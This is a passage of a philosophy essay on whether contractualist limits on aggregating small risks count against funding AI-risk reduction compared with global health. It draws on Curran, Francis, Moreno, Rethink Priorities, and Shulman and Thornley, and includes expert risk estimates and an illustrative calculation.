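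Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. According to Francis, the objection is that it would be bizarre to put an identified life ahead of any number of trivial harms but let the same harms outweigh a life we cannot identify. Horton adds that such a view does not really capture the conviction behind partial aggregation, that we should prevent a death rather than any number of trivial harms.

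Francis answers that the difference between the two cases matters, because an identified victim can complain of being left to certain death and no Californian can do so before the random choice. The Individualist Restriction also supports the distinction. We may drive to a pharmacy for aspirin even though this puts a pedestrian at a tiny risk. If that risk to one person does not make the headache irrelevant, exposing more people to the same risk cannot make it irrelevant either.

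Francis responds to the second part of Horton's objection with the example of in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015 on one estimate, and in-flight systems make up between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Francis acknowledges that the true figure could be quite different, but it is very probably at least one. Few people think it obvious that we must stop making the systems. If production instead leaked a chemical that would kill several known people with a rare allergy each year, the case for stopping would seem much stronger.

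The example shows that people react differently to the two kinds of death, but not that they should. Alastair Norcross used similar cases to argue that we don't really believe trivial harms can never outweigh a death. Francis accepts that some readers will still insist on preventing the random death, and says these readers may have to give up the Individualist Restriction.

Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, answers Horton on different grounds. Horton's argument involves a series of decisions, and Wu shows that the same problem arises even when no decision carries any risk. Wu argues that the problem comes from a conflict between partial aggregation and certain principles about how choices at different times must fit together, and that we should reject those principles.

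### Rejecting the premises

Steuwer rejects Francis's first premise. In one of Steuwer's cases, we can prevent either Bob Johnson from losing a leg or ten deaths that will fall at random among 40 million Californians. Steuwer would save the leg. Each Californian faces a risk of one in four million, and none of them may let Bob lose his leg to avoid a risk that small. Each would have to call an ambulance for him, for example, even if calling carried the same risk. Steuwer concludes that they cannot complain if a third party puts Bob first. The argument relies on the same idea as Curran's Sacrifice Test, and it would apply equally to Ted and the 800 New Yorkers.

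Even if each person must accept a risk individually, we may not be justified in imposing it on all of them together when we know that some will die. Steuwer responds that describing the choice as ten deaths against one leg already assumes the ex post view, and that we should instead describe it as a choice between saving one person's leg and slightly reducing the risk to very many people. Francis replies that both descriptions are accurate, so nobody begs the question by pointing out that people will die.

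Steuwer also argues that preferring to save the ten lives over Bob's leg creates a cycle of preferences. Most people would give all 40 million Californians a vaccine that prevents a two-month limp, even if it killed ten of them at random, so they prefer preventing the limps to saving ten lives. Most would also save Bob's leg rather than prevent the limps. Preferring the ten lives to the leg completes the cycle. Francis accepts this but points out that partial aggregation produces cycles even without risk. The cycle is therefore more a reason to doubt partial aggregation in general than a reason to put the leg first.

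Steuwer also concedes that a large enough number of statistical victims could justify overriding one identified person's claim, much as most people who believe in rights think we may violate them to avert a moral catastrophe. This makes the ex ante view easier to accept in the Andromeda case. It also gives longtermists a possible reply, because the populations they have in mind are enormous. However, the ten deaths in the case of Bob's leg are certain, and the concession leaves open whether an unlikely catastrophe with the same expected number of deaths would be enough.

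The second premise is controversial too. Lazar accepts a limited form of aggregation but does not assess every claim by comparing it with one other claim. Lazar thinks a person might have to give up the chance to save both their own legs if this would spare enough other people the loss of one leg each. If our duties to rescue others determine which claims count, as Lazar suggests, the number of people affected can influence whether someone has a claim at all.

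That would undermine Francis's argument but would not be enough to support Curran's conclusion. Curran needs to explain why it matters whether people's risks are correlated, and not only how many people are at risk. Curran also relies on the separateness of persons, the idea that leads Francis to the second premise.

Jakob Lohmar, whose doctoral research at Oxford is on longtermism, agrees with Curran that the standard ex ante and ex post views fit poorly with it. But in a 2023 talk to the university's *DPhil Seminar*, he argued that both views are highly implausible and that correcting their faults makes them compatible with longtermism. He also defended an alternative that the literature had largely overlooked, and concluded that rejecting full aggregation does little to make longtermism less plausible.

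Lohmar does not appear to have published the argument since, and Francis's paper seems to be available only as a Global Priorities Institute working paper. In the 2025 article, Curran thanks Francis for comments but does not discuss the 2024 argument, and does not seem to have published a reply.

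## Applying the argument to actual work on AI risk

In Curran's example, Arthur knows exactly how much his donation will lower the risk. Real donors and governments have to estimate how much a project would reduce each person's risk, and decide whether to assess a single grant or the whole programme it belongs to.

### Measuring the reduction in risk

Many people think the risk from AI is far higher than the one-in-a-million starting risk in Arthur's choice. Curran holds that her argument still applies to larger risks, because a claim's strength depends on how much the project changes a person's prospects. Long-term projects change them very little, whatever the starting risk, because we cannot predictably control the distant future. Suppose future people face a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and a donation lowers it by five in ten million. Each of them has a claim of 0.0000005, the same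 as the inhabitants in Arthur's choice.

A project still can't remove more risk than there was to begin with, so ex post contractualism gives almost no weight to eliminating a risk that is already tiny, however bad the outcome would be. Curran welcomes this consequence, which lets the view resist Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to justify handing money to a stranger.

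Curran allows an exception for projects that reach the future reliably, such as leaving money in trust, and possibly another for speeding up progress through research, health care and literacy. But if progress arrives five years early, each later person is only slightly better off and so has only a weak claim.

The second exception is for people who are badly off. If future people face a large risk, their expected wellbeing is low, and we may have reason to give extra weight to even a small improvement for them. Curran leaves this open. The extra weight would have to be huge to change the result in a case like Arthur's, where each patient's claim is about two million times stronger than each inhabitant's and the patients are badly off too.

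### Natural disasters and the defence of whole programmes

The companion chapter includes a case called Natural Disaster, in which a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. An engineering project would remove the danger, but the same money could save Donald, a patient in a faraway city who will die without treatment. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But the residents would all die together or not at all, so each has a claim of only 0.0005, both ex ante and ex post. Under contractualism, we should therefore save Donald.

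Most people would find this very hard to accept. Governments seem obliged to protect cities from disasters, even when the money could have helped patients in urgent need. A moral theory that forbids this protection looks refuted, and Curran agrees that the implication would be a serious problem for contractualism.

Curran's first defence is to assess whole programmes. A single flood barrier may never save anyone, but a country that builds hundreds of them can expect some to be needed. Curran compares funding a single project to buying a lottery ticket instead of saving one person's life, where a winning ticket saves 100,000 people. If the lottery has, say, 1,000 tickets, the buyer cannot reasonably expect to save anyone. But someone who buys one ticket in each of 4,600 such lotteries has a 99 per cent chance of winning at least once. Ex post, the claims in favour of buying the tickets are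 almost as strong as those of the 4,600 people who could have been saved for certain. When claims are of roughly equal strength, contractualists can decide between them by counting the people on each side.

The defence works only ex post, where the verdict on a set of decisions can differ from the verdicts on the individual decisions. This feature helps here, though critics usually treat it as a fault. Ex ante, a resident's claim grows only to the extent that the programme lowers that resident's own risk, so Donald's claim may still take priority.

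Even ex post, the defence does not cover every programme that seems worthwhile. Suppose a disaster programme has a 70 per cent chance of saving lives. A claim against death discounted by 30 per cent is clearly weaker than Donald's, so a fully non-aggregative view rules out the programme. Curran suggests two responses. Contractualists could accept the limitation, since they can at least justify the programmes it would be most absurd to forbid. Or they could adopt a partially aggregative view, on which claims discounted by 30 per cent are relevant to Donald's and can together outweigh it. The second response justifies far more programmes, but it gives up Scanlon's ban on combining claims.

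Curran also admits that useless projects could "piggyback" on useful ones. If a set of flood defences is justified because it will almost certainly save many lives, it remains justified when we add a project that contributes nothing but does not cost too much. An assessor therefore needs a way to decide which projects belong together, and Curran does not offer one.

Longtermists might hope to defend their own projects by judging them together as a programme. Curran thinks this is impractical, because at odds like Arthur's it would take millions of projects to make success likely. The projects would also have to address separate dangers, because a one-in-a-million risk cannot fall by more than one in a million.

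The second defence is that success is unlikely mainly because the disaster may never happen. Engineers know how to make buildings withstand earthquakes, and city authorities can plan evacuations, but these measures may never be needed. The chance that they will be needed rises over time. If the 0.05 per cent risk of an eruption is annual, the volcano has a 39 per cent chance of erupting within 1,000 years and a 92 per cent chance within 5,000, so defences that last long enough will probably save a city.

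Curran argues that catastrophes in the far future are different because, although they may be very likely, we do not know how to prevent them. Considering a longer period does not make our present efforts any more likely to work. Contractualism can therefore support some projects with very distant benefits, such as durable protection against a recurring hazard, while rejecting most of the projects that longtermists favour.

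### How much control we have over AI risk

Both replies assume we have little control over the far future. But the inhabitants in Arthur's choice face an AI catastrophe within their own lifetimes. At the start of the chapter, Curran grants that we can perhaps make reasonable estimates of our effects over a few decades or even a few hundred years. So even if we can't control what happens in the year 10,000, we may still be able to protect people alive now. Whether actual work on AI risk does better than Arthur's donation is an empirical question.

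Whether Curran's argument applies to work on AI risk depends partly on why the work's success is uncertain. If researchers have reliable safety methods and the only doubt is whether a dangerous system will ever appear, the work resembles earthquake engineering. If dangerous systems are likely but nobody knows whether the methods will control them, the work is closer to the way Curran describes the far future.

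Recent estimates of the danger vary widely. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports experts' estimates of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses slowly up to 2030, the median estimate is 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

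*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was. Their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The self-selected audience at the Harvard event gave a median answer of between 40 and 60 per cent to a similar question.

These figures measure the danger, but there is much less evidence on how far safety work reduces it. One study, reported by the University of Queensland (2026) and in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, compares expert judgments of the risks with and without extra safeguards. The 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were at least 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. With "pragmatic",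 cost-effective safeguards, only five kinds stayed above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

The experts therefore seem to think that a broad effort could lower some risks by several percentage points. But "catastrophic" in this study includes financial losses above $100 billion and the collapse of democratic norms, so the results do not show how much anyone's risk of death would fall. They also do not show the effect of a single grant.

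### An illustrative calculation for eight billion people

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, and one grant lowers its probability by one in a billion. Each person then has a claim with a strength of 0.000000001, and the grant saves eight lives in expectation. The same money could save one patient from certain death.

Now suppose that a worldwide programme of ten million such grants lowers the probability by one percentage point. Each person has a claim of 0.01, and the programme saves 80 million lives in expectation. The same money could save ten million patients, so the ratio of expected lives saved is eight to one, as it is for a single grant. All these numbers are invented. The risk is fully correlated, so the ex ante and ex post methods agree.

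| View | One grant or one patient | Whole programme or ten million patients |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted aggregation | Grant | Programme |
| Fully non-aggregative | Patient | Patients |
| Partially aggregative, if a relevant claim must be at least half as strong as its rival | Patient | Patients |
| Partially aggregative, if a hundredth is enough | Patient | Programme |

Only the last row changes, and a one-in-a-hundred risk of death is not obviously too low to be relevant. Curran's Sacrifice Test excludes tiny risks of death because Harry may not let the child choke to avoid such a risk. If his risk were one in a hundred, many people would think he could refuse to cross the road, and Curran would need some other reason to exclude the claim. On Francis's view, any risk of death is relevant to a certain death, so both the grant and the programme win.

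The fully non-aggregative verdict is much harder to change. Even a programme that eliminated a 10 per cent risk of universal death would give each person a claim only a tenth as strong as a claim against certain death, so the latter would take priority. None of the expert medians above is high enough to change this.

The last row also creates a puzzle for donors. Each of the ten million grants has lower priority than helping a patient when we assess it alone, but all of them together have higher priority. A government deciding whether to fund the entire programme can reasonably assess it as a whole. A donor who contributes one grant to a programme that will go ahead anyway changes the risk by only one in a billion. If the donor could still justify the grant by citing the full percentage point, so could someone who funded a useless project.

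### AI safety compared with global health

The philosopher Marina Moreno considers a choice between malaria nets and research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend. She applies a stricter view than any Curran considers. In *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, Moreno (2022) describes this view as holding that larger numbers do not make an outcome better, and that if we can save either five people or one, we should give each group an equal chance.

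This view seems at first to favour the far future, because so many people may live then that the person with the most to gain from our help, and the worst-off person of all time, will probably be among them. Moreno thinks this argument fails because it ignores how unlikely we are to help any of these people.

Moreno then argues that the ex post method could rescue longtermism if our help reached future people separately, like a medicine that slightly lowers each patient's own risk of death. But Moreno thinks work on AI alignment is more like making a ship less likely to sink, since a misaligned superintelligence would shape the world for all future populations at once.

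Moreno makes an exception for risks that are "sufficiently tractable", and suggests that the view may favour the near or medium term, where we have a better chance of making a difference. Comparing malaria nets with alignment research, Moreno observes that misaligned AI may never affect anyone now alive, whereas malaria certainly will. The 2026 forecasts weaken that contrast because they place some of the risk before 2050, but they do not show that alignment research is tractable enough to qualify for the exception.

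In Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*, Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author defend global health on ex ante contractualist grounds. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bednets. Their argument resembles Curran's ex ante argument, but they add that any particular future person is extremely unlikely ever to exist, which further weakens that person's claim.

They concede that AI work would take priority if the risk to people now alive were high enough and we could reduce it by enough, but they doubt that most people believe this. They note a common assumption that efforts to reduce extinction risk might lower it by one in 10,000. Even if this means a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, each person's claim is only 0.0001.

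They also discuss a case that bears on the table above. Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, while helping Amy would save half a life, but they think an ex ante contractualist should probably help Amy. If a claim of 0.01 is too weak to count against 0.5, it is certainly too weak to count against 1, so the patients take priority over the worldwide programme.

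However, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, a typical bednet donation also gives nets to many people and makes each of them only somewhat safer. Suppose a net costs $5 and, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, nets save a life for about $4,000. Then 800 nets prevent one death, and each recipient's claim is about 0.00125. That is far stronger than a claim based on the single AI grant, but only an eighth as strong as one based on a programme that cuts the risk by a full percentage point. Even allowing for the extra years of life that a child stands to lose, an ex ante view that forbids all aggregation would favour the programme over the nets.

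Bednets do much better ex post because deaths from malaria are largely independent of one another. A large donation will therefore almost certainly save someone, and that person has a claim close to 1. This makes the case for bednets over a highly effective AI programme stronger than it is on the ex ante method that Fischer and the co-author use. Both methods still favour bednets over the single grant, and both would put an identified patient who will otherwise die ahead of the programme.

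### Self-interest and the duties of developers

Governments may have reasons to reduce catastrophic risk that do not depend on future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters for the sake of people alive today. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they consider 0.5 points a better estimate.

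On the lower figure, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Using a low official value of $7 million per life and a high discount rate for future benefits, they value this at $646 billion. About 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

This calculation aggregates small reductions in risk across 330 million people, each with a claim of only about 0.00055. Curran could accept every number and still say that such claims do not outweigh the claim of a patient facing certain death.

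But Shulman and Thornley say that even entirely selfish Americans have reason to want the spending. Split equally, the cost is about $1,200 per person, and the benefit to each American alive today is worth nearly $1,600. If everyone paid for their own protection and valued it at more than it cost, nobody would need to add up different people's claims. In practice, taxes do not fall equally, and people differ in how much they would pay for safety. The conflict over aggregation also returns if the government could spend the same money on patients who will otherwise die.

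The estimate gives limited support to AI safety work specifically. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance out of a projected total of about $320 billion, and they do not say how much of the risk reduction comes from that spending. Their argument for the 0.1-point figure is a judgment that the measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the ways the decade might go.

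Curran's argument concerns only reasons to help others, so it does not count against what people choose to spend on protecting themselves. It also does not settle what AI developers owe to the people they endanger. Arthur is deciding whom to help, and he did not create the risk to the 100 million inhabitants. A company that releases a dangerous system exposes people to a risk they would not otherwise face, and many non-consequentialists think causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. The company cannot justify leaving its system unsafe by pointing out that the money would save more identifiable people in a hospital.
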